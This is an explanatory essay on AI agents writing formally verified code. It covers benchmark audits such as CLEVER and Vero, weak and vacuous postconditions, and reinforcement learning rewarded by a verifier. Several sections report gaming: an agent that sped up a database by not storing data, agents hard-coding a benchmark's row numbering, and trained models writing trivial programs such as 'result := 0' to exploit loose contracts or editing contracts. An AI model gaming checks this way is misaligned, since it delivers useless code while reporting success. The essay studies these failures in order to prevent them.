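DafnyBench, from 2024, sets one of the easier tasks. The model receives a Dafny program without its invariants and assertions, and has to restore enough of them for Dafny to accept the program. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the best success rate was about 68% in the original study. In a September 2025 rerun with newer models, the best single model reached about 89%, and all the models together solved about 96%. A team can get the higher figure in practice by running several models on each task and keeping any answer the verifier accepts, but it has to pay for all the runs.

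The rerun was part of *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), a larger study that also had models write the code themselves. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. Success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

Those three sets contain different problems, so the rates don't isolate the effect of the language. In early 2026, Zhao and colleagues removed this difference in AlgoVeri by writing equivalent contracts for 77 classical algorithms in all three languages. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 40.3% of them in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. The languages rank in the same order as in the earlier study, but Dafny's rate is about five times Lean's, compared with three times before.

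Annotating small, existing Dafny programs is now nearly a solved problem. In a 2026 study, two models succeeded on 108 of 110 programs (98.2%).

Agents took longer to meet specifications in Lean. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, written when Claude Code was new, reports that the agent could complete many complex proof steps on its own but still needed an expert to manage the project. By 2026, agents could finish most short Lean tasks without such an expert, although the benchmark scores didn't show it.

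### The audit of CLEVER

CLEVER is a Lean benchmark of 161 short problems adapted from HumanEval. Each has four steps:

1. Write a formal specification from an English description.
2. Prove that it is equivalent to a reference specification written by a person.
3. Write the program.
4. Prove that the program meets the reference specification.

In the original evaluation, no system completed all four steps on more than one of the 161 problems. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) repeated the test with Claude Code running Opus 4.6, Codex CLI running GPT-5.4, and OpenHands running the open model Kimi K2.5. Opus 4.6 completed 59 problems, GPT-5.4 completed 56 and Kimi K2.5 completed 35. The original evaluation used older models, different tools and a 600-second time limit, so the increase can't be attributed to the models alone.

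An agent that thought a task was impossible had to report this and support its diagnosis with an argument or a counterexample. Sosso and colleagues merged and inspected Claude's reports, and concluded that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were faulty. They sent every finding to the CLEVER team, which accepted all of them and is correcting the benchmark. Reports from the other two agents, which Sosso and colleagues hadn't used to compile the list, support this conclusion. Claude's reports had marked 81 tasks as faulty, 80 for the reference specification and one for a helper definition. GPT-5.4 reported a faulty reference specification in 76 of these tasks, and Kimi did so in 62.

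In 48 of the 80 cases, the author had encoded the condition incorrectly in Lean. The most common mistake was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q", which happened in 15 problems. Suppose the task is to return the largest element of a list. The condition "if the list is not empty, the result is its largest element" allows any result for an empty list. But "the list is not empty, and the result is its largest element" is false for an empty list whatever the program returns, so the specification is infeasible. Another 12 problems had precedence errors, where Lean groups the parts of a formula differently than the author intended. In 21 cases, the author had misread the English description.

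Other fixed parts of the benchmark made four tasks infeasible. Two of them depended on unsolved conjectures, one about Collatz sequences and one about prime Fibonacci numbers.

| What the agent achieved | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four steps, out of 161 tasks | 59 | 56 | 35 |
| Program proved against the reference, out of 161 | 104 | 105 | 77 |
| The same, out of the 78 tasks without faults | 70 | 72 | 53 |
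| Program proved against the agent's own valid specification, out of 157 | 151 | 142 | 118 |

The first and last rows count a task as solved if at least one of two runs succeeded, or at least one of three for Claude in the first row. With a sound reference, the two stronger agents wrote a program and proved it correct about 90% of the time.

The second and third rows also show how often an agent satisfies a specification that is wrong. Of Claude's 104 verified programs, 34 were verified against a faulty specification. This happened more often when the fault made the specification weaker. An infeasible specification blocks every proof, so an agent that works on it long enough may notice the fault, but a missing condition only makes the proof easier. For all three agents, the proof step exposed only about half of the faulty references. Anyone who gives an agent a contract should therefore take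 seriously a report that it cannot be satisfied, and should not treat a successful proof as evidence that the contract was right.

### Why equivalence with one reference is a poor test

Claude compared its specifications with the reference ones and judged its own to be valid readings of the English for 159 of the 161 problems, but it could prove only 67 equivalent to the reference. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's reasoning and found it reliable.

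Faulty references explain most of the gap. On the 80 problems with sound references, Claude wrote 78 valid specifications, but only 65 matched the reference. The other 13 failed to match because the English descriptions were ambiguous, most often about inputs at the edge of the allowed range. For example, if a description asks for the largest element of a list and doesn't mention empty lists, one author might reasonably require −1 for an empty list and another might reasonably leave that case open. A program that returns 0 for an empty list meets the second specification but not the first, so no agent can prove the two equivalent.

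Sosso and colleagues tried to close this gap by giving Claude guidelines on edge cases and structure, along with example inputs and outputs. This raised the number of valid specifications from 147 to 157 but lowered the number that matched from 59 to 56. They then asked Claude to list every admissible reading of the 105 problems for which it hadn't written a matching specification with the guidelines. Claude wrote 290 candidates, and 15 of them matched, covering 11 problems.

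The test can also accept specifications it should reject. If P is the generated specification, Q the reference and f a program, CLEVER asks for a proof that

for every f: (P(f, x) for every x) ⇔ (Q(f, x) for every x).

Suppose P is "the list is not empty, and the result is its largest element", and Q is "the list is not empty, and the result is its smallest element". No program satisfies either one on the empty list. Both sides of the equivalence are therefore false for every f, so it holds even though P and Q describe opposite tasks. Claude proved two such equivalences on faulty problems.

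One repair is to compare the specifications on each input, by requiring a proof that P(f, x) ⇔ Q(f, x) for every f and x. On [3,1,2], a program that returns 3 satisfies P but not Q, so the proof fails, as it should. The other repair Sosso and colleagues suggest is to require, for each specification, a program that provably meets it, which shows that the specification can be satisfied.

Claude succeeded on 151 of the 157 feasible tasks (96.2%) when agents were allowed to prove their programs against their own valid specifications. CLEVER therefore no longer distinguishes between strong agents, and its low official scores mostly reflect the benchmark rather than the agents' ability.

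### Contest problems and whole repositories

Success rates are much lower on harder problems. In VeriContest, a model must write a specification, a Rust program and a proof for each programming-contest task. On its 687 LeetCode problems, GPT-5.5 succeeded end to end on 5.51%, and Claude Opus 4.7 on 1.88% with a single attempt per problem. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) report 7.79% in *Verified but Vacuous* for their own system of seven cooperating agents, also running on Opus 4.7. That system had ten samples per problem and a different limit on repairs, so the results are only loosely comparable. Claude's 96.2% on CLEVER came from a model of similar age, but VeriContest's problems are harder and its specifications are checked differently. VeriContest runs each generated postcondition on test cases, including wrong outputs that the postcondition should reject, whereas the validity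 of the CLEVER specifications rested mainly on the agents' judgment.

When functions call one another, one loose contract can make the functions that rely on it impossible to verify, as with `Sort` and `Smallest` in the previous section. *Local Success Does Not Compose* (September 2025) tested models on writing contracts for Dafny programs of this kind, and their success rate stayed below 8%.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, August 2026) tested agents on whole repositories. The researchers translated 43 real projects into Lean, 30 from Python and the rest from Dafny, Verus and Coq, with 743 functions to implement and 2,705 specifications to prove. One specification for a bank ledger requires that creating an account that doesn't exist yet gives it a balance of 0. A program could meet that specification and still empty every other account, so in the repositories translated from Python, several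 specifications constrain each function.

A repository counts as solved only if the agent proves every specification in it. The best agent solved 27 of the 43 repositories (63%). Ten repositories remained unsolved, whether or not the agents received working code to start from, and on the hardest ones the best agent proved none of the specifications. The agents tended to work on each specification separately when they first needed to build a library of shared lemmas. When they wrote the code themselves, they sometimes replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler one that met the same specifications. On harder repositories, their rewrites broke proofs or builds elsewhere.

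The 63% result on Vero shows that by mid-2026 agents could keep code and proofs consistent across many files when the contracts were already fixed. The increase from below 8% does not measure one year's progress, because Vero supplies the specifications, which models in the earlier study had to write, and its agents could run Lean as they worked.

Vero also lets an agent submit a proof that a specification is impossible to satisfy or that the reference code is wrong. These proofs exposed several errors that people had missed while preparing the benchmark, and they would have caught the infeasible references in CLEVER. They can't reveal that a specification is too weak, because correct reference code satisfies such a specification.

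### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

All these benchmarks need a written specification for each program, and few existing programs have one. In October 2026 Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem avoided this problem by taking their specifications from existing tests, as Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes.

The tests came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests on open-source software. A fuzz test resembles a property-based test with a very simple property. A short program passes generated bytes to a library, and the test fails if anything crashes. Anthropic and Theorem turned each test into a theorem about the compiled program:

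for every input s smaller than 64 MB, running the program on s ends in a normal exit.

A normal exit rules out crashes, memory-safety errors such as writing past the end of a buffer, and failed assertions. The number of possible inputs smaller than 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude's no-crash proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test calls into the software, in 123 libraries. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, and Rocq's kernel checked them. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for targets that Claude could not prove, so the figure of 239 does not show what share of targets Claude proved.

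The whole project took a few weeks, whereas verification of this kind has typically taken experts years. The proofs are very long, though. Smith (2026) gives the total in the title *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, which works out at about 750,000 lines per entry point. OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proof for a binary of 18,000 instructions at around 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction. Nobody could review that by hand, so people have to rely on the kernel to check the proofs and read only the theorems and the model of the computer.

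The result is limited to what that model describes, which is a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified version of Linux. The program has to be statically linked, which means its file already contains all the library code it uses. The proofs don't cover errors caused by several threads running at once, libraries loaded while the program runs, or faulty hardware. They also don't cover functions that the fuzz tests never reach, even in the same libraries.

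Most servers and laptops don't use RISC-V, and compiling the same source code for another processor produces a different program. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a machine-checked proof that covers a whole Linux process on x86, the processor family in most PCs, which is harder to model than RISC-V. The proof shows that the RISC-V limit can be overcome, but it covers one program, so it doesn't show that this can yet be done for 123 libraries.

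### What a deliberately partial specification buys

"The program never crashes" is a very weak postcondition. For a program that sorts lists, it allows all 40 candidate outputs for [3,1,2], and a program that ignores its input and exits also satisfies it. The proofs are still valuable because the agent could not choose the program. The libraries already existed, people use them, and other tests check what they return. The proofs rule out one class of serious bugs in software that otherwise seems to work.

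A partial specification like this takes little work to write, since the same sentence applies to every library and nobody has to define what a correct image or XML document looks like. A fuzz test that checks more can make it stronger. If a test compresses data, decompresses it and asserts that the result equals the original, the proof shows that this holds for every input within the size limit.

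Failed proofs were useful too. According to OpenNET, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser. But the postcondition only rules out crashes, so an agent that may change the code can satisfy it by rejecting input that the library ought to handle. The maintainers therefore have to review the patches and run their ordinary tests.

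The same sort of guarantee is much less useful for new code. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier system in which a model writes a program in Dafny, Dafny verifies it, and a compiler translates it into Python. With Opus 4.7, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for HumanEval, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny had checked, for example, that these programs terminate and don't read past the end of an array, but not that they do the task. The system's prompt included an example without a postcondition, so the model was following instructions. Vempaty and colleagues blame the practice of reporting such results as a single acceptance rate, and name the AxDafny evaluation by Breen and colleagues as one of the few exceptions.

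Agents can sometimes meet fuller specifications as well. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, conforms to the published standard. For Python, which has no complete formal definition, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the language in Rust and used Verus to prove that it follows a formal description of how the standard interpreter, CPython, behaves. That proof does not establish whether the description is right, so the project ran 1.7 million random programs through both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the other 850 or so programs were all known edge cases.

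In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), agents running Opus 5.5, a newer model, copied CPython's functions into Lean line by line, tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and then proved theorems about the copies. By 9 November a second agent had reviewed and accepted 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython. The work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of which describe ways for ordinary Python code to crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. The theorems are about the Lean copies, and only the tests connect those copies to the C code that people run. Anthropic's no-crash theorems prove much less about each library, but they apply to the compiled program itself.

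In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) draw on their work at a verification company to argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. The CLEVER audit supports this argument. The two stronger agents failed about one time in ten on sound references, while the people who wrote the references had made a mistake in half of them.

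## Postconditions that a trivial program satisfies

A verifier accepts a program f if f(x) belongs to the set of admitted outputs A(x) for every allowed input x. How the program arrived at f(x) doesn't matter. A program that always returns the same value c therefore passes whenever

c ∈ A(x) for every allowed x,

and a program that returns its input unchanged passes whenever x ∈ A(x) for every allowed x. The empty list passes a bare "ascending order" postcondition because it belongs to every A(x).

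The trivial program is also the easiest to prove, because a method that returns the empty list has no loops, while a real sorting method needs invariants for each of its loops. An agent that retries until the verifier accepts its code can end up with the trivial program simply because it is easier to prove, and training can make this more likely. Code with an honest mistake can also satisfy a loose postcondition, as the earlier sort that drops repeated values does.

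People usually leave out a clause because it seems too obvious to write down, but clauses also get lost later. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of the translated specifications while building their vericoding benchmark and found a handful with trivial solutions. Some had lost a condition when a language model translated them from one verification language to another. In others, the human author had never captured everything in the English description.

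### Recurring forms

The same few mistakes turn up across very different tasks.

| Task | Postcondition | Program that passes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count how often k occurs in a list | The result is at least 0 | Return 0 | The result equals the number of positions that hold k |
| Sort a list | Ascending order | Return [] | The output is a permutation of the input |
| Double every number in a list | The output is as long as the input | Return the input | Each output element is twice the input element in the same position |
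| Sort a list | Ascending order, same length, same set of values | List each value once in order, then repeat the largest to fill the length | Each value occurs as often as in the input |
| Find the common elements of two lists | Every element of the result is in both lists | Return [] | Every element that is in both lists is in the result |
| Compress a file | Decompressing the compressed file restores the original | Copy the file both times | A condition on the format or size of the compressed file |
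| Search a sorted array | Anything, with a precondition that no array meets | Any program | A precondition that the intended arrays meet |
| Sort a list | The output equals `SlowSort(xs)` | Call `SlowSort` | A limit on running time, or a ban on the call |

The sort that gets the counts wrong returns [1,2,2] for [1,1,2]. It still has to order the values, so trying constant outputs would not reveal this gap in the postcondition.

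The extreme case is a method with no postcondition. Dafny's developers use the example of a binary search without an `ensures` clause. Dafny still checks that the search never reads outside the array, but the search would pass even if someone changed any of its return statements. If the contract only requires the result r to be between −1 and the last index, a program that always returns −1 satisfies it. That program still passes if the contract also requires a[r] to equal the key whenever r is at least 0, because this clause never applies when r is −1. It fails only when the contract also requires the key to be absent from the array whenever r is −1.

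An impossible precondition can come from a small slip. Suppose the author of a search method wants a non-empty array in strictly ascending order and writes:

```dafny
  requires a.Length > 0
  requires forall i, j :: 0 <= i < a.Length && 0 <= j < a.Length
             ==> a[i] < a[j]
```

The second clause of the precondition omits the requirement that i < j. When i and j are both 0, it requires a[0] to be smaller than itself, so no non-empty array satisfies it. Any method body therefore meets the specification vacuously. The mistake shows up when someone tries to verify a call to the method, because no caller can prove the precondition.

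A contradictory postcondition normally has the opposite effect, because no body can satisfy it. But if the method has no body yet, Dafny assumes that its contract holds. Dafny's developers describe an unwritten `Find` method whose contract promises an index strictly between `start` and `end`. If a caller passes 0 and 1, no such integer exists, so Dafny assumes something false and can then prove any later assertion in the caller, including false ones.

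Contracts often refer to helper definitions, and those can be empty. If a contract requires `IsSorted(ys) && IsPermutation(xs, ys)` but both helpers always return true, every program passes even though the contract looks complete, so reviewers have to read the helpers too. When Bursuc and colleagues had a model translate specifications, they used a second check to catch postconditions that had become `ensures true` and function bodies that had become a default value.

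A helper can also contain too much of the solution. Bursuc and colleagues note that in existing benchmarks the specification sometimes repeats an implementation of the algorithm, which the agent can call or copy. *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (2026) gave the coding agent Codex formal specifications for a distributed data store and barred it from copying any reference implementation.

*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) recommends using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification. The agent then writes a fast program and proves that the two agree. This postcondition is strong, so an agent that just copies the slow program still produces correct results, but slowly. In Dafny, marking the slow program `ghost` prevents compiled code from calling it. The agent could still rewrite the same algorithm under another name, so speed needs a separate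 test.

### Common elements of two lists

Lahiri discusses a Dafny contract, written by GPT-4, for finding the common elements of two arrays. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". Rewritten for lists, with shorter names and a trivial body, it looks like this:

```dafny
method Common(a: seq<int>, b: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall x :: x in r ==> x in a && x in b
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] != r[j]
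{
  r := [];
}
```

The first clause requires every element of the result to be in both lists. The second forbids repeats, so the common elements of [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] are [2] rather than [2,2]. A correct program meets both clauses.

For the lists [1,2,3] and [2,3,4], the contract admits [], [2], [3], [2,3] and [3,2]. The first three omit at least one common element. The empty list passes for every pair of lists. It satisfies the first clause because "x is in r" is false for every x, which makes the implication true, and it satisfies the second because it has no two positions to compare.

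Lahiri's correction changes `==>` in the first clause to `<==>`, so that "implies" becomes "if and only if". Here is what happens to the empty result under each version:

| x | In the result []? | In both lists? | "Implies" | "If and only if" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | True | True |
| 2 | No | Yes | True | False |
| 3 | No | Yes | True | False |
| 4 | No | No | True | True |

The corrected contract accepts only [2,3] and [3,2] for these inputs. It still correctly accepts the empty list when the two lists have nothing in common.

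An equivalence consists of two implications, and a different trivial program satisfies each one alone. Returning the empty list satisfies "everything in the result is in both lists", and returning every distinct element of `a`, here [1,2,3], satisfies "everything in both lists is in the result".

The missing half of the contract would also have made the proof harder. A real program might go through `a` and collect each element that is also in `b`, skipping those it already has. Under the original contract, the main loop invariant is that everything collected so far is in both lists. Proving the corrected contract also requires the invariant that every common element among those already visited is in the result, which an agent working from the original contract never has to find.

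Only an automated test exposed the gap. The reviewers may have missed it because the first clause sounds like a direct translation of "elements that occur in both lists", which is a natural English description of the task. But the English phrase means all such elements, while the formula only restricts which elements may appear.

With ten common elements, the original contract allows 9,864,101 outputs (every subset of the ten, in every order), and the corrected one allows 10! = 3,628,800. The correction removes only 63% of the outputs, but that includes every incorrect one. The number of outputs a contract allows is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it can cause.

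### What lean-zip's round-trip theorem leaves open

lean-zip is an implementation in Lean of zlib, a widely used compression library. According to de Moura, Claude wrote both the code and the proofs with minimal human guidance, in an experiment by Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. The main theorem is that

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

for every compression level and all data smaller than 1 GB (1,024³ bytes). De Moura explains the size limit as a by-product of how Claude built the proof, which a human engineer would probably have removed.

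Decompressing a compressed file must return the original, since a compressor that corrupts files is useless. But two functions that return their input unchanged also satisfy this postcondition, so the contract needs another condition to exclude them.

Requiring the output to be smaller than the input would make the specification impossible to satisfy. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones (for n = 3, 8 against 1 + 2 + 4 = 7). Recovering every input requires a different output for each one, so a lossless compressor must fail to shorten at least one string of each length. Real compressors work because the files people store are far from random, but that set of files has no formal definition. A team can instead set a size limit for a fixed collection of files, which is a test rather than a theorem about all inputs.

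Requiring the output to follow the zlib format would exclude plain copying. However, DEFLATE, the compression method inside zlib, allows uncompressed blocks, so a program can wrap the input in them and satisfy both the format requirement and the round-trip postcondition without compressing anything.

The theorem also constrains the decompressor only on files produced by lean-zip's compressor. If the compressor used only stored blocks, the decompressor could reject every other kind of block and still satisfy the theorem, but it would fail on most zlib files from other programs.

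De Moura reports that, besides this theorem, Claude proved round trips for raw DEFLATE and for gzip, a related file format, and that the Lean version passed zlib's existing test suite. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* adds that the proofs cover Huffman coding, which gives common symbols shorter codes, and the CRC32 checksum, which detects damaged data. Passing the test suite is the main published evidence that the program behaves like zlib rather than only decompressing its own output correctly.

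These other checks matter more once agents start to optimise the code. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes how agents repeatedly changed lean-zip to make it faster, with Lean rechecking the proof after each change. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of test files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 for a Rust implementation, though some other libraries were faster still and lean-zip used more memory. If the round trip had been the only condition and speed the only goal, the best program would have been one that copies the file. A proof that the fast version produces the same output as the original would rule out such a program, and a benchmark that records the compressed size would also expose it. In February, de Moura reported that work on such a proof was under way.

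Some of lean-zip had no specification at all. For the kirancodes.me post, a Claude agent spent a night fuzzing the code, after the post's author had removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know it was verified. In 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the Lean code. It did find a way to crash the module that reads ZIP archives, for which nobody had proved anything. A 156-byte file that claimed to hold several exabytes of compressed data made the module request that much memory, and the program stopped. The standard `unzip` tool compares the claimed size with the actual file first. (The agent also found a bug in Lean's runtime, which belongs to the trusted base.)

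### The database that stopped storing data

A coding agent made a database about six times faster by no longer storing data, according to a story Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told in a conference talk. Lorica retold it in November 2026 in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which Stoica co-wrote, gives a fuller account and cites *The Time Is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, a May 2026 paper by several of the same researchers, as the original source.

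The program was a key-value store, a simple database in which a client saves a value v under a key k with `put(k, v)` and retrieves it with `get(k)`. The benchmark filled the store with predictable values that a program could generate from a seed, a starting number that always leads to the same sequence. The agent's version kept the seed and recalculated each value when the benchmark called `get`. It passed every correctness test even though it never stored the clients' values, which is a more basic failure than losing data in a crash.

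The intended condition was

after put(k, v), get(k) returns v, for every value v,

assuming that no later `put` has replaced it. The tests checked this only for the values that the benchmark generated. For those, recalculating is as good as storing, just as the empty list is as good as a sorted one when the contract requires only ascending order.

Krentsel and colleagues identify two faults. The requirements omitted the condition that the store must keep whatever the client supplies, and the benchmark used values unlike those of real clients. They remark that few people would think to write down such a requirement, and that they hadn't either. A proof would have helped only with the second fault. If the contract had included the condition above, a proof would have had to cover every v, and the agent's version would have failed even with the same predictable benchmark. Without that condition,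 the verifier would have accepted the program, as the tests did.

They propose adding the requirement, switching to unpredictable values and possibly having a monitor compare returned values with the ones written. They also cite a second case with the same structure, in which an optimiser had to balance work between the "experts" of a language model, the parts of the network that each handle some of the input. It improved its score by sending some experts no work, because the objective measured balance but did not require every expert to take part.

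Even a full proof that results are correct may not rule out this kind of shortcut when the goal is speed. GenDB-V is a database engine that agents wrote and formally verified. Database Architects' *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026) examines its results on TPC-H, a standard database benchmark, and finds that the agents had hard-coded how the benchmark numbers its rows. The ninth order, for example, always has the number 33, so the engine can calculate an order's position from its number instead of looking it up. The code checks that the data follow this pattern, so the shortcut need not produce wrong answers. But the proof doesn't cover the engine's speed, and a speed-up that relies on the benchmark's numbering is unlikely to carry over to a company's own data.

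### When a loose postcondition is right

Many tasks have several correct answers, and a good specification should admit all of them. In a street grid of 10 by 10 blocks, every shortest route between opposite corners is 20 blocks long, and there are 184,756 of them. A suitable postcondition requires the result to be a route from start to finish that is no longer than any other. It admits all 184,756 routes, so it is formally weak, but none of them is wrong. A program that returns a fixed route can't pass, because that route won't exist on most maps. The same applies to a task that accepts any timetable in which no teacher has two classes at once.

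An author could make the specification strong by asking for the alphabetically first of the shortest routes. The agent would then have to prove something nobody needs, and a standard route-finding algorithm might fail because it returns a different route of the same length. The algorithm would also be harder to replace later.

Whether a loose postcondition does harm can depend on how callers use the result. One benchmark task from Bursuc and colleagues is to add two binary numbers, stored as lists of digits with the lowest digit first. The postcondition requires a list of zeros and ones whose value is the sum. For 1 + 1 it accepts [0,1], [0,1,0], [0,1,0,0] and so on, because extra zeros at the high end don't change the value. This is fine if callers convert the list back into a number, but not if they compare the lists to test for equality.

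Sorting has the same problem when the elements are more than plain numbers. Suppose a program sorts the records (2, Ann), (1, Bo) and (2, Cy) by number. Both "Bo, Ann, Cy" and "Bo, Cy, Ann" are ascending permutations of the input. The input is in alphabetical order, and if the user wants to keep that order within each number, only the first result is right. The contract must then also require that records with equal numbers stay in their original order.

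Completeness is what matters in all these cases. Lahiri's measure of it alters the expected outputs and records the share of altered outputs that the specification rejects. It does not require the specification to reject them all, because an altered output can also be correct, as when [2,3] becomes [3,2] in the common-elements task.

A few tasks can be specified completely. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, where the output must be (x + y) mod 256. Each of the 65,536 possible input pairs has one right answer. Even so, this specification covers only the arithmetic, and timing and power consumption would need their own conditions.

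For larger programs, it often makes sense to prove only some of the important properties. Dafny's developers note that a missing postcondition is frequently intentional, because a team may only want to rule out run-time errors, as in the proofs that existing libraries don't crash.

ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) gives an example from a decoder for Zstandard, a newer compression format. The decoder builds a table in which each row holds a symbol, a number of bits to read and a base value. Adding the bits it has read to the base value gives the number of the next row. Language models proved four properties of this table in Lean:

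1. It has the right number of rows.
2. Each symbol has as many rows as its probability calls for.
3. Every step leads to a row that exists.
4. For each symbol in use and each possible next row, exactly one of the symbol's rows leads there.

A fast decoding loop relies on these facts. If the third were false, for example, the decoder could read outside the table. In most languages, such assumptions would appear only in comments. The models took about 20 minutes and used a fraction of the monthly quota of a $20 subscription, but they had to change the table-building code to make it easier to prove.

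The four properties don't determine the table. They all hold however its rows are ordered, but a decoder with reordered rows would turn a valid file into nonsense. The theorem also applies only when the function that builds the table succeeds, so a function that always reports failure would satisfy it. The decoder's unit tests partly cover both gaps by comparing the function's results with three sample tables from the published standard. Proving that the function succeeds for every valid list of probabilities would rule out the function that always fails. Ruling out a wrong row order for every input would require specifying the order itself, which the standard gives as an algorithm.

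## What models do when they are rewarded for passing the verifier

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A verifier seems well suited to scoring because it checks every input and persuasive prose doesn't affect its result, but its scores are only as reliable as the specification. A weak postcondition can let a bad program through, and using that postcondition in training can do more harm by teaching a model to write such programs routinely.

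A model rewarded for passing the verifier can write a program that exploits a clause missing from a fixed specification, or, if it writes the specification itself, make it easy to prove.

### A fixed contract with a missing clause

Max Tan's MIT thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, documents the first case. Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 618 Dafny tasks from the vericoding benchmark and kept 265 others for validation. Each task had an English description, a contract and an empty method body to fill in. The reward r for an answer was

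- r = 1.0 if the program compiled and Dafny verified it,
- r = 0.1 if it only compiled,
- r = 0 otherwise.

An answer that changed the contract or told Dafny to skip the proof also received 0.

The average reward on the validation tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Compiling alone earns 0.1, so Dafny verified between 53% and 58% of the answers. Tan then read the logged answers, which covered five validation tasks. In one task, Cowbell Packing, the contract required only that the result be at least 0, and the model's entire method body was `result := 0`. In another, about the area of a farm, the contract required the result to equal `RemainingFarmArea(a, b)`, a function whose formula appeared in the prompt, and the model simply called that function. During training, the answers to the five tasks became shorter and hardly changed from one checkpoint to the next.

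Tan calls both solutions specification hacking, but the constant matters more to someone who has to accept the code, because it is useless. The call to the helper function returns the right area for every farm, so a user would have no reason to complain. It is mainly a problem for training, because the model earns the full reward without having to work out the formula.

Tan inspected only five of the 265 tasks, too few to show how common either solution was or how much of the 0.581 came from exploiting weak contracts.

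The training method helps explain why such solutions spread. It compares eight answers to the same task and adjusts the model according to each answer's advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the eight rewards) / (their standard deviation).

If all eight answers receive the same reward, the model learns nothing from that task. If each answer verifies with probability p, the chance that a group of eight contains both successes and failures is

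1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

This is 0.8% when p is 1 in 1,000 and 57% when p is 1 in 10. An untrained model will rarely prove a real algorithm correct, but it can easily happen to write `result := 0`. Tasks with missing clauses would therefore provide much of the early training signal, apart from the partial credit for compiling. That partial credit also made the model drift towards templates that compiled but didn't verify.

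### What filtering the tasks changed

Tan next had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the benchmark on how well the contract matched the English description, how much of the solution the contract gave away, and how hard the task was. Only 1,149 tasks passed the filter. Of the 677 tasks from the source used in the first experiment, 196 passed.

Training on the filtered tasks was much less successful. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.003 to 0.247, then fell to 0.097 by the end of the run. The last figure is an average reward, although the thesis's abstract calls it a pass rate of 9.7%. The average would have been about the same if nearly every program had compiled and none had verified.

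The fall from 0.58 to 0.10 doesn't measure how much hacking there had been, because the filter removed easy tasks as well as faulty ones and the new set included tasks from other sources. Filtering also leaves fewer easy successes, so by the formula above, more groups fail completely and the model learns nothing from them.

A third experiment used a larger model, Qwen3-30B, which could make up to four attempts and saw Dafny's error messages between them. A success on attempt t earned a reward of 0.75^(t−1), and changing the contract subtracted 0.5. The share of held-out tasks solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. The model, the reward and the number of attempts had all changed, so it is unclear which helped. The model seldom repaired a failed proof; 87 of the 90 successes in the validation logs came on the first attempt. In the training logs, answers shrank to nothing or almost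 nothing in about half of the runs that began with a failure.

### Keeping the model from editing the contract

A model can also try to weaken a fixed contract by editing it. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, designed a reward that makes this unprofitable:

s = Ω − a − 3b + 2v.

Here Ω is the weighted share, from 0 to 1, of the program's required statements that Dafny can prove. The other variables are each 0 or 1. a is 1 if the contract has changed, b is 1 if the program assumes something it should prove, and v is 1 if the whole program verifies without cheating. A program that verifies only because the model changed the contract scores between −1 and 0. An incomplete proof without cheating scores between 0 and 1, so cheating always scores lower than a partial attempt. The researchers count the required statements before the model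 begins, because otherwise it could raise Ω by adding a loop invariant of `true`, which is trivial to prove.

Training with this reward raised a 35-billion-parameter model's success rate on held-out DafnyBench tasks from 66.1% to 93.5%. The same model trained with a plain pass-or-fail reward reached 71.0%.

The check compares the returned contract with the one supplied, so it can't detect a weak supplied contract. On Cowbell Packing, `result := 0` would earn the maximum score of 3.

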